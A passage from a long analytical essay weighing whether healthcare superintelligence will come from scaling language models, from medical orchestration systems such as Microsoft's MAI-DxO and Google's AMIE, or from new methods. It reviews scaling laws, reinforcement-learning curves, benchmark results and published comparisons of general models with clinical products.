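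He also doubts that a model has to keep learning after deployment. It can take in about a million tokens at once, which he compares to days of human learning, and he thinks broad training together with this temporary learning "may just be enough". His goal is what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", AI systems at or above the intellectual level of Nobel Prize winners. He puts the chance of getting there within ten years at 90%, and his hunch, which he rates at about 50/50, is that it will take one to three years.

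Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. He is almost certain that skill at verifiable tasks will carry over to these, and says it has already begun to. Still, he is least confident about discovery, which Reis-Filho and Chang consider an indispensable part of a healthcare superintelligence. Anthropic sells general-purpose models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

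### What scaling laws predict

The most precise evidence for scaling concerns the loss, the measure of how badly a network predicts the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

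L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second and third terms are the extra loss due to the model's limited size and limited training data, respectively. They shrink as N and D grow but never reach zero.

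Multiplying the data by ten divides the third term by 10^β. Hoffmann and colleagues published a β of 0.28, which leaves 52% of the term. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph, fitted the formula again and got a β of 0.366, which leaves 43%. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the results differed because their own fitting program had stopped too early.

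We can use the corrected constants to estimate how much the loss would fall for a real model. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The last column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss, with a floor of 1.817 | Typical probability of the correct token |
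|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| Ten times the data | 0.082 | 0.032 | 1.931 | 14.5% |
| Ten times the data and parameters | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| Unlimited data and parameters | 0 | 0 | 1.817 | 16.2% |

The computation needed is roughly proportional to N times D, so the third row takes about 100 times as much as the first, and it removes a little over half of the avoidable loss. These figures are extrapolations, because the runs used to fit the formula stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. They also assume that ten times as much text of similar quality exists.

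Scaling laws make large investments less risky, since developers can test a method on small models and predict how well a large one will perform. They also show how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, whereas earlier work had advised increasing size much faster. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same computation as an older model called Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, and scored 67.5% on a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

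### Why a lower loss is not medical skill

Chinchilla's lower loss came with higher test scores, and supporters of scaling rely on this connection, but it is only an observed tendency. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) cautions that loss "can be an imperfect proxy" for performance on language tasks, so its researchers also checked their conclusions on other tests.

One problem is that the loss is an average that weights every token equally. In a hospital letter of 1,000 tokens, a single token might give the dose of a drug. A model that raises its probability for the correct dose from 50% to 99% becomes much more useful to the patient, but its average loss on the letter falls by only 0.0007. The tenfold increase in data in the table lowers the loss by 0.043, about 60 times as much, and all of that could come from better guesses about phrasing. The loss on general text is therefore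 weak evidence of whether a model gets doses right.

A model also lowers its loss by correctly predicting an outdated recommendation in an old textbook. The floor E is separate from the limit on diagnostic accuracy because E depends only on how unpredictable text is, while a diagnosis can require information that more text cannot supply, such as the result of a blood test the patient has not had.

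### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because developers can score the result they want. Amodei said that Anthropic's models improve on a wide variety of such tasks in a "log-linear" way, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. This trend cannot continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes a curve that levels off:

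P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^k)

P is the share of tasks the model gets right after computation C. P₀ is its starting share and P_max is its ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k determines how steeply the curve rises. For example, suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80%, and k is 1. It reaches 50% at C_mid, about 75% with ten times as much computation and about 79% with a hundred times as much. Extending a log-linear trend from the 50% and 75% results would have given close to 100% for the third.

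*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed mathematically that the two curves can approximate the same training process over a limited range, so they can look alike over the range that developers have tested. When fitted curves were used to predict results later in training, their accuracy depended on the training data and the subject tested. A steady trend so far is therefore weak evidence about where the ceiling is.

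For medicine it matters even more whether training on one subject improves a model in others, because developers can automatically check work in mathematics and code but little of clinical practice. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one model improved where the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training made it better at coding but did not help on every task.

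They explain this with a model in which a network first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and training mostly changes the choice. Suppose the untrained network would use strategy 1 in 50% of attempts at a new question, strategy 2 in 30% and strategy 3 in 20%, and that training on similar-looking questions rewarded strategies 1 and 2 equally. In the limit of long training, the network drops strategy 3 and uses the other two in their old proportions, which means strategy 1 in 62.5% of attempts and strategy 2 in 37.5%. If only strategy 2 works on the new question, the network's success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only strategy 3 works, it falls from 20% to zero.

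The theory depends on simplifying assumptions, but the researchers also saw the range of strategies narrow in practice. Over 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in Qwen's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Training may have taught the model new strategies or made rare ones common, but 16 attempts are too few to tell. The difference matters for discovery because a model that only gets better at choosing among strategies it already has may never find a treatment that requires a new one.

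These models are small and their training was short and narrow, so the results do not refute Amodei's claim that broad training leads to generalisation. They do show that a company cannot assume its progress in mathematics will carry over to medicine, and would have to measure whether it does.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

The remaining form of scaling is to use more computation on each question, by letting a model reason for longer or try several times. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, 16 attempts give a 56% chance and 100 attempts give more than 99%.

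Repeated attempts do not help with problems that a model has almost no chance of solving. Before training, Qwen solved 3.8% of the problems in a planning test called BoxNet on a single attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. If its chance had been 3.8% on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts, so its chance on most problems must have been close to zero. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its BoxNet scores to 9.9% and 51%. In mathematics itself, training more often raised the score on one attempt but lowered the score within 1,024.

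The formula also applies only if somebody can recognise the right answer among the attempts. A computer can do this for a proof or a program, but a doctor who receives 100 different diagnoses for the same patient still has to work out which one is correct, and the test that would settle it may be expensive or dangerous. Longer reasoning may still help, but extra computation is less useful where checking an answer is slow.

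### Hard general tests in 2026

Critics have often cited tests that language models fail as evidence of what scaling cannot achieve. In 2026, models passed or nearly passed two of the hardest of these tests.

The first, FrontierMath Tier 4, is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its original 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Three months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the problems changed, but that cannot account for most of the difference.

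ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* gave the best frontier model's score as 0.5%. In July the foundation reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the puzzles, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with other models' scores.

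Anyone who concluded in the spring that models of this kind could not solve such puzzles was proved wrong within six months, so a low score on a current test is a poor reason to believe that scaling will fail, in medicine or elsewhere. But outsiders cannot tell how much of Astra's improvement came from computation and how much from new methods, and the 37-point gap between its two scores came from the surrounding software, with no change to the model. Both tests also have answers that a computer can check, which puts them in the class of tasks about which Amodei is most confident. Most of medicine falls outside that class.

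### General models against clinical products

A more direct test is to compare general models with products made for medicine. In 2023, Google adapted its general model PaLM 2 to medicine. Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, reached 90.2% with OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special medical training. They used MedPrompt, which showed the model similar solved questions, had it write out its reasoning and combined several of its answers. The general model scored higher, but with help from software around it, and Microsoft had a commercial stake in GPT-4. AMIE, Google's system for diagnostic conversations, has since lost some of its advantage over general models.

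*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent comparison. The team, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, first tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against two widely used clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026 with the newer general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The journal's *Peer Review File* contains two rounds of reviewers' objections and the team's answers.

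The revised study had three stages. In the first two, the systems answered 500 questions from MedQA, then 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring rules that physicians helped to write. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the HealthBench answers by majority vote. The general models scored higher in both stages, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on HealthBench.

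The third stage used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's private version of GPT at work. The researchers added Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary in its search results, for comparison. Twelve American physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer, for 1,800 ratings in total. The raters scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4 and marked any harmful or invented content. They could also leave notes, and the researchers later sorted the notes on low-scoring answers by type of error.

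| System | Type | Average score (1 to 4) | Questions refused | Errors in raters' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 3.62 | 1–3% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 3.54 | 1–3% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 3.52 | 1–3% | 19 |
| Google AI Overview | Search feature | 3.27 | 6% | 33 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical product | 3.24 | 1–3% | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical product | 3.17 | 19% | 20 |

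The only statistically significant differences were between the top three systems and the bottom three. Even the lowest average was above 3, which the researchers counted as acceptable, and the systems did not differ significantly in harmful or invented content. OpenEvidence's weakest score was 2.84 for clarity, and it received 13 of the 18 notes about disorganised answers. The notes on UpToDate, which leave out refusals, list about as many errors as those on GPT-5.2 and Claude. The notes were optional, so these counts are only a rough guide.

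All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products. Agreement among their rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.65 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). They agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89% to 95% of scores were within one point of each other. The ratings are therefore good evidence of which systems these physicians preferred overall, but poor evidence of which of two answers was better.

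### The objections to the study

One reviewer's main complaint was that the first version was circular, because OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only judge, and an OpenAI model got the top score. The panel of three judges reduced this problem but did not remove it, because the judges were also among the models being tested. The researchers accepted that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement. The ratings also addressed the objection that the general models might have seen MedQA and HealthBench during training, because the hospital's questions had never been public.

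The researchers did not test the systems under equal conditions either. They reached the general models through programming interfaces and turned on their search tools, but the clinical products had no such interface, so the team typed questions into a web browser. Hidden instructions or length limits may have affected those answers. The reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers declined because clinicians see each product's normal format in practice. The timing also differed on the two public tests, for which the team queried the clinical products between September and November 2025 and the general models in February 2026. All the answers to the hospital's questions were from February.

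The choice of questions may have favoured the general models too. Clinicians had originally put these questions to a GPT model, and they might take others, such as a quick guideline search, to a reference product. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak (*Generalist Versus Specialist*, 2026) that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. He and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, considered the hospital's questions the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that raters might prefer general models partly because they are more fluent and conversational.

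OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It alleged that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, who led the work, told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. One of the journal's reviewers pointed to NOHARM, a test of clinical safety on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one.

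The study is nevertheless strong evidence that marketing a product as medical does not guarantee better answers. Free summaries from a search engine did about as well as the two clinical products. Ghassemi said that general models often outperform smaller specialised ones once they are large and complex enough to take in data from specialist fields, as the bitter lesson would predict. The experiment cannot confirm that explanation, because the makers of the clinical products do not disclose how the products work. A clinical product might do worse because its underlying model is older, its search tool finds poor sources or its format is harder to read. Adding the same medical software to GPT-5.2 might improve it. After review, the researchers narrowed their conclusion, writing that scale and general reasoning "may outweigh" medical tuning for particular tasks. They did not test models trained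 on hospitals' patient records, which is a different kind of specialisation.

The clinical products are also built on language models, so the study compared different versions of the same technology. Its results are evidence against specialisation as these two companies practise it, but they do not show whether language models of any kind can become a healthcare superintelligence. General models could beat every clinical product and still reach a limit that only a new idea would remove.

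## The case for building a medical system around existing models

Supporters of a middle position would build a medical system around today's language models. They think the models already have most of the medical knowledge they need but lack the organisation of a medical practice, including a procedure for choosing tests, a check on costs, and access to guidelines and records. Microsoft, the Google team behind AMIE, the company OpenEvidence and Niraj Jha's group at Princeton University all hold some version of this view.

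Microsoft leaves the language model unchanged and directs it with an orchestrator, while Jha's group retrains a model on medical facts. Google has done both. OpenEvidence does not disclose how its product works, and general models scored higher than it did in the NYU Langone comparison, so the best evidence for the middle position comes from the published systems.

### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

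Most medical tests for AI give the model a case summary in which somebody has already picked out the findings that matter. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system can find them for itself. The team, from Microsoft, turned 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) between 2017 and 2025 into a set of interactive exercises called SDBench. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive.

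Each exercise starts with a few sentences about the patient. At each turn the player, who can be a doctor or a program, may ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only if the player asks for it specifically, so the player must name a test rather than request "blood work". If the published case lacks a result, the Gatekeeper makes up one that fits, because replying "not available" would reveal that the test was not on the path to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight, but concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

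Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, and they thought it had graded four of those too strictly. A case costs $300 per visit plus the price of each test, mostly taken from the 2023 price list of a large American health system.

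Microsoft's orchestrator is called MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator). It has one language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between the leading candidates.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
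- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to be informative.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates, then asks a question, orders a test or makes a diagnosis. It diagnoses only when its confidence passes a threshold. In one version, a separate instance of the model adds up the spending so far and prices the proposed tests, and the panel can cancel a test after seeing its price.

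In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In its first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed the answer, and the case cost $795. The panel did better because it asked for different information, and a system that does this can exceed the accuracy limit set by the original record.

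### How much the panel added

| Who diagnosed | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

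Microsoft's announcement emphasised the comparison between its system's 85.5% and the physicians' 20%. The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, and the best of them got 41% right. But they were all generalists, who would normally refer patients like these to specialists. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and had no colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools, partly because the published cases are online. They worked only on the 56 most recent cases, although the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set. The result therefore shows that the system is far better at rare diseases than a generalist working from memory, but it is little evidence of how the system compares with a hospital team. Nori and colleagues ask whether a team would be the right comparison.

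Comparing MAI-DxO with the model inside it, o3, is a more useful test of the middle position. Out of 304 cases, o3 alone solved about 239 and a single panel with no budget limit solved about 249, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining several panels raised the total to about 260, a significant gain, but this version had several attempts at each case and o3 alone had one. A fairer control would combine several runs of o3 in the same way. Weaker models benefited more from the panel, which improved accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. The gain was significant for every model except o3 and the similar o4-mini.

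The savings are more impressive, because the budgeted panel matched o3's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. However, bare o3 was instructed to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. Some of the savings may have come from telling the model that cost mattered, which could be done by adding one sentence to o3's instructions, without a panel.

SDBench also contains no patients who are healthy or have harmless complaints. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone could do well on it but would be dangerous in a family doctor's practice. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. They also note that price leaves out some things that matter to patients, including a test's risks and the wait for its result.

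### Microsoft's forecast

In November 2025 Suleyman, a co-author of the paper, forecast that medical superintelligence was two to three years away, or between November 2027 and November 2028.

MAI-DxO's results bear on only one part of his definition, expert-level diagnosis, and only for very hard cases. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) described the system as a research demonstration not approved for clinical use, and said it needed testing on everyday complaints and in real clinics. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so a current one might score higher on SDBench, but even a perfect score would not show that it can plan and predict in working clinics, which his definition also requires.

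### Turning medical facts into training questions

Dedhia, Kansal and Jha think the model itself needs to be taught medicine. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that a model trained on general text learns a field from the top down, picking up surface patterns from whatever people happened to write. A medical student starts with basic facts and learns to combine them. If expertise depends on that order, training on more internet text is an inefficient way to produce it, and a small model taught this way could outperform a large one.

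Their lessons come from a knowledge graph, a database in which each point is a concept and each link is a relation between two concepts, such as "aspirin may treat heart attack". They used an existing graph with 9,958 concepts and 44,561 links, which combines part of a large medical vocabulary, the Unified Medical Language System, with a database of drugs. Their software turns it into questions as follows:

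1. It picks a starting concept, favouring those it has used least.
2. It follows one, two or three links at random without returning to a concept. One possible path is that diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, which causes anaemia.
3. A language model writes a vignette and a multiple-choice question that connects the first concept to the last without stating the relationship.
4. A stronger model, which can see the path, writes out the reasoning that leads to the answer.
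5. Two models, including the one that wrote the question, check the question, reasoning and answer against the path, and the software keeps the question only if both approve.

For the diabetes path, a question might be what a blood test would show in a tired patient with long-standing diabetes. The model being trained would have to work out the intermediate step, kidney disease, on its own.

Dedhia and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 24,000 of these questions and their explanations, which took about 20 hours on eight high-end processors. They tested the resulting model, QwQ-Med-3, on ICD-Bench, which has 3,675 new questions that they made in nearly the same way and divided equally among 15 categories of disease. These questions require two to five links. According to their project page, QwQ-Med-3 scored 84.72%. It outperformed o3 and Google's Gemini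 2.5 Pro in all 15 categories. Those two models were competitive on common problems such as cancer and heart disease, but fell further behind on less common ones such as congenital abnormalities.

Several features of the test favoured QwQ-Med-3. The same model wrote the training and test questions from the same graph. Dedhia and colleagues removed training questions whose complete path appeared in the test, but allowed partial overlaps because they wanted QwQ-Med-3 to reuse individual facts. They also gave o3 and Gemini one attempt per question, while the open models, including their own, could take a majority vote over up to 16 attempts. Voting added 2 to 3 points to QwQ-Med-3's score on four established medical exams, which is a rough guide to how much it may have helped here.

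Those four exams are also the best evidence of whether what the model learned carries over to other questions. When both models used voting, QwQ-Med-3 beat the original QwQ by 0.2 to 1.6 points on three of them, but on MedQA it scored 85.4% to the original's 87.1%. The training produced a large gain on questions from the graph and almost none on these exams. Dedhia and colleagues reply that the established exams mostly test recall, whereas theirs tests reasoning. That may be true, but better results on reasoning problems from another source would be more convincing.

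The explanations also have a weakness, because the model that wrote them could see the path and was justifying a known answer. One training question concerns a 16-year-old girl with drooping eyelids whose height is at the 25th percentile. The path runs through Turner syndrome, a genetic condition that usually makes girls very short. According to the explanation, their height is often below the 5th percentile, yet the 25th "certainly" fits. Training on this example may teach a model to dismiss evidence against its conclusion.

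### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used the same graph for reinforcement learning. Their aim was to reward a medical model for correct intermediate steps without paying doctors to mark them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, which has less than half as many parameters as QwQ-Med-3, on 19,660 questions, and then applied reinforcement learning to another 5,000. The score for each response was

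R = answer score + min(1.2 · c + 0.3 · h, 1.5)

The answer score is 0.1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The variable c is the share of the terms in the question's path that appear in the model's reasoning, and h is 1 if at least two of them appear and 0 otherwise. The software reduces the second part of the score if the text is repetitive.

The formula is easy to compute and needs no human judge, but it checks vocabulary, not logic. A response that mentions every term in the path but chooses the wrong answer scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while one that reaches the right answer by another route, without using any of those terms, scores only 0.1.

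Even so, the method worked well on ICD-Bench. Fine-tuning on all the training questions gave a score of 75.95%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 83.62%. Although the model had trained on paths of at most three links, it correctly answered 89.33% of the 225 five-link questions, the longest in the benchmark, and beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on them. On the hardest level, it scored 59.05% and QwQ-Med-3 scored 49.69% when both used voting. In trials with a smaller model, reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning did not consistently beat fine-tuning alone, which supports the group's view that a model needs the basic facts before it can learn to combine them.

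The two papers show that a small model can cheaply learn a structured body of facts and use it better than much larger models. That could help a hospital that wants to run its own model and keep patient data on site. But neither paper demonstrates the "superintelligence" in the first one's title. Dedhia and colleagues compared their model with other models but not with doctors, and the graph contains only relations that people have already recorded.

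### AMIE's two agents

Google's AMIE began as a system for diagnostic conversations. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Lievin et al., *Nature*, June 2026) describes a version that also manages patients over several visits. This version divides the work between two agents because patients expect quick replies, but a good treatment plan takes longer.

The dialogue agent talks to the patient. It runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google trained further on real and simulated medical conversations, exam questions and summaries of patient records. It has access to the whole conversation and updates its notes at every turn. The management agent works in the background, comparing the case with clinical guidelines and drafting a plan for tests and treatment. It revises the plan every few turns, so the dialogue agent may be working from a slightly outdated version. After the conversation,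 the management agent writes a final plan from everything the patient said.

Google compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases, with actors playing the patients by text chat. Specialists rated the plans against British guidelines. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, AMIE matched the physicians on treatment decisions overall and beat them on the accuracy of its plans. After the first visit, the raters judged 95% of AMIE's plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians'.

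Reviewers raised doubts about this comparison in reports that *Nature* published with the paper. One pointed out that the physicians worked in India and Canada and might have done better if judged against their local guidelines. Another read the transcripts and thought one physician behaved in a way no real doctor would. The same reviewer tried AMIE and found it slow, and many of its questions seemed more like a medical student's than a diagnostician's.

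A third reviewer asked where AMIE's ability came from. Google had changed the underlying model, the training data and the design since the previous version, so nobody could tell whether the medical system or a better Gemini was responsible. The reviewer requested an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component at a time.

The Decoder reports that the specialised setup greatly improved the performance of Gemini 1.5 Flash but gave the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash almost no advantage. Newer general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored about as well as the full AMIE system on RxQA, Google's test of drug knowledge. The Decoder explains that the setup had forced the older model to reason in steps, cite guidelines and avoid inventing facts, which the newer model did unaided.

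Another possible explanation is that the newer model was already close to the top of the rating scale, leaving the ratings little room to improve even if the setup still helped with rare, difficult patients. But MAI-DxO's results fit The Decoder's explanation. The panel made weaker models much more accurate, while o3's gain was small and uncertain, which is the pattern the bitter lesson predicts.

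### Agent frameworks on top of reasoning models

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*. They collected 862 hard multiple-choice questions from eight medical datasets and tried nine ways of structuring a model's work. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 27.8% right on its own and about 35% with MDAgents, a framework in which copies of a model discuss each question in groups sized according to its difficulty. Shao and colleagues conclude that structuring a model's work and its built-in reasoning complement each other.

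Much of the gain needed no agents. An instruction to reason step by step raised o3-mini's score to about 33%. This comparison across four OpenAI models shows what each kind of structure added beyond that instruction:

| Model | Step-by-step instruction | One model playing several experts | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 27.9% | 24.2% |
| o1-mini | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.0% |
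| o3-mini | 33.0% | 34.5% | 35.2% |

MDAgents did worse than the simple instruction on three of the four models and better only on o3-mini, the strongest. In the AMIE result, by contrast, the weaker model gained most. Shao and colleagues suggest that agents are most valuable with reasoning models, but o1-mini is also a reasoning model and MDAgents lowered its score. The method most like MAI-DxO has one model play several experts, and it improved the scores of all four models by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

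The team's choice of questions may exaggerate these gains. They kept questions that fewer than half of the tested models had answered correctly, so the bare models' own mistakes helped select the questions. A model that was merely unlucky on a question would tend to do better on another attempt, with or without agents. The team acknowledges that the selection is partly circular. Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of an orchestrator's work, such as ordering tests and controlling costs. The models are also old (o3-mini appeared in early 2025), so the study does not show whether structure would still improve the models of late 2026.

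The study's clearest result is that o3-mini without agents was as accurate as GPT-4o with agents, at about a tenth of the cost or less. Someone with a fixed budget should therefore buy the better model before adding agents, as Shao and colleagues also advise.

### Costs, audit trails and current guidelines

Supporters of medical systems reply that accuracy is only part of what a hospital needs. King and Nori argue that an orchestrator can combine different sources of data and make a system safer, easier to audit and easier to adapt. Because MAI-DxO works with models from several companies, a hospital could also replace the model without rebuilding everything around it.

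The argument from cost has the most evidence behind it. Running o3 on an SDBench case cost about 15 cents, while the tests cost thousands of dollars, so even a system that uses ten times as much computation is worth having if it avoids one unnecessary scan. A better model can fix weaknesses in reasoning, but somebody will still have to supply the prices of tests at a particular hospital. It is less clear that a panel of five simulated doctors is the best way to use those prices, since a price list with a short instruction might do nearly as well.

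An audit trail is a record of how a system reached its answer. MAI-DxO's panel produces one as it works, listing its leading hypotheses, their probabilities and the objections to them. A doctor could use this to find where a diagnosis went wrong. But the record is also generated text, and the answer need not follow from it. A reviewer of AMIE found that its background reasoning had recommended teaching a patient with depression to recognise the symptoms of heart attack and stroke. Google's team replied that this error had not reached the final plan. The record allowed the reviewer to find the error, but it also showed that a system can produce a sound plan despite mistakes in its reasoning. The reviewer asked how often this happens, which a hospital would need to know before relying on such records.

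Access to current guidelines is useful because a model's parameters stay fixed after training, so even a very large model cannot have learned a recommendation that changed last month. AMIE avoids this problem by consulting the guidelines themselves, and a hospital could replace the British ones with its local ones. General models can do some of this too because they can search the web, as the ones in the NYU Langone study did. The remaining advantage of a medical system is that the hospital decides which documents the system uses and can check which one it relied on.

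The Decoder makes a similar point about patient records, using the example of MIRA, a German system that works inside a simulated hospital record and can order tests and write prescriptions. Better models may remove the need for the software that compensates for the current model's weaknesses, but the software that connects the model to the hospital will still be necessary, because a model cannot use reasoning to find out a test result it has no permission to read.

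These advantages are good reasons to build medical systems, but weaker evidence that such systems will become superintelligent. Access to prices, guidelines and records would let a system make full use of its model's ability, and better information would raise the limit on its accuracy. But the reasoning still has to come from the model, and neither MAI-DxO's panel nor AMIE's second agent has clearly added much to a strong model. MAI-DxO's panel also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the system does not learn from the diagnoses it misses.

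## The case that new ideas are needed

Bigger models and better orchestrators both start from the language models that exist today. A third group of researchers thinks these models lack something a healthcare superintelligence would need. Their argument has three premises:

1. Medicine requires certain abilities, such as learning from each patient.
2. Current models do not have those abilities.
3. More training of the same kind will not supply them.

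If all three are true, medical superintelligence requires a conceptual advance, meaning a new method or design that provides an ability more computation and data alone would not. Critics can reject any of the premises. Suleyman's definition of medical superintelligence doesn't mention learning from patients, so someone can accept it without agreeing that medicine requires such learning. Amodei expects broad training to produce abilities that nobody trained for. Claims about what models cannot do go out of date quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 scores showed in 2026.

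### Two medical versions of the argument

Reis-Filho and Chang describe the best general models as "necessary, yet insufficient on their own". They set out five requirements for a biomedical superintelligence:

1. It must represent biology in enough detail to capture how a disease works, from molecules up to the whole patient.
2. It must treat time as central, updating its forecast for a patient after every treatment and test.
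3. It must propose experiments that could prove its own ideas wrong, and revise the ideas when they fail.
4. It must pass evaluations whose data, comparisons and tolerance for failure match the way people will use it.
5. It must work inside a larger system of memory, tools and independent checks.

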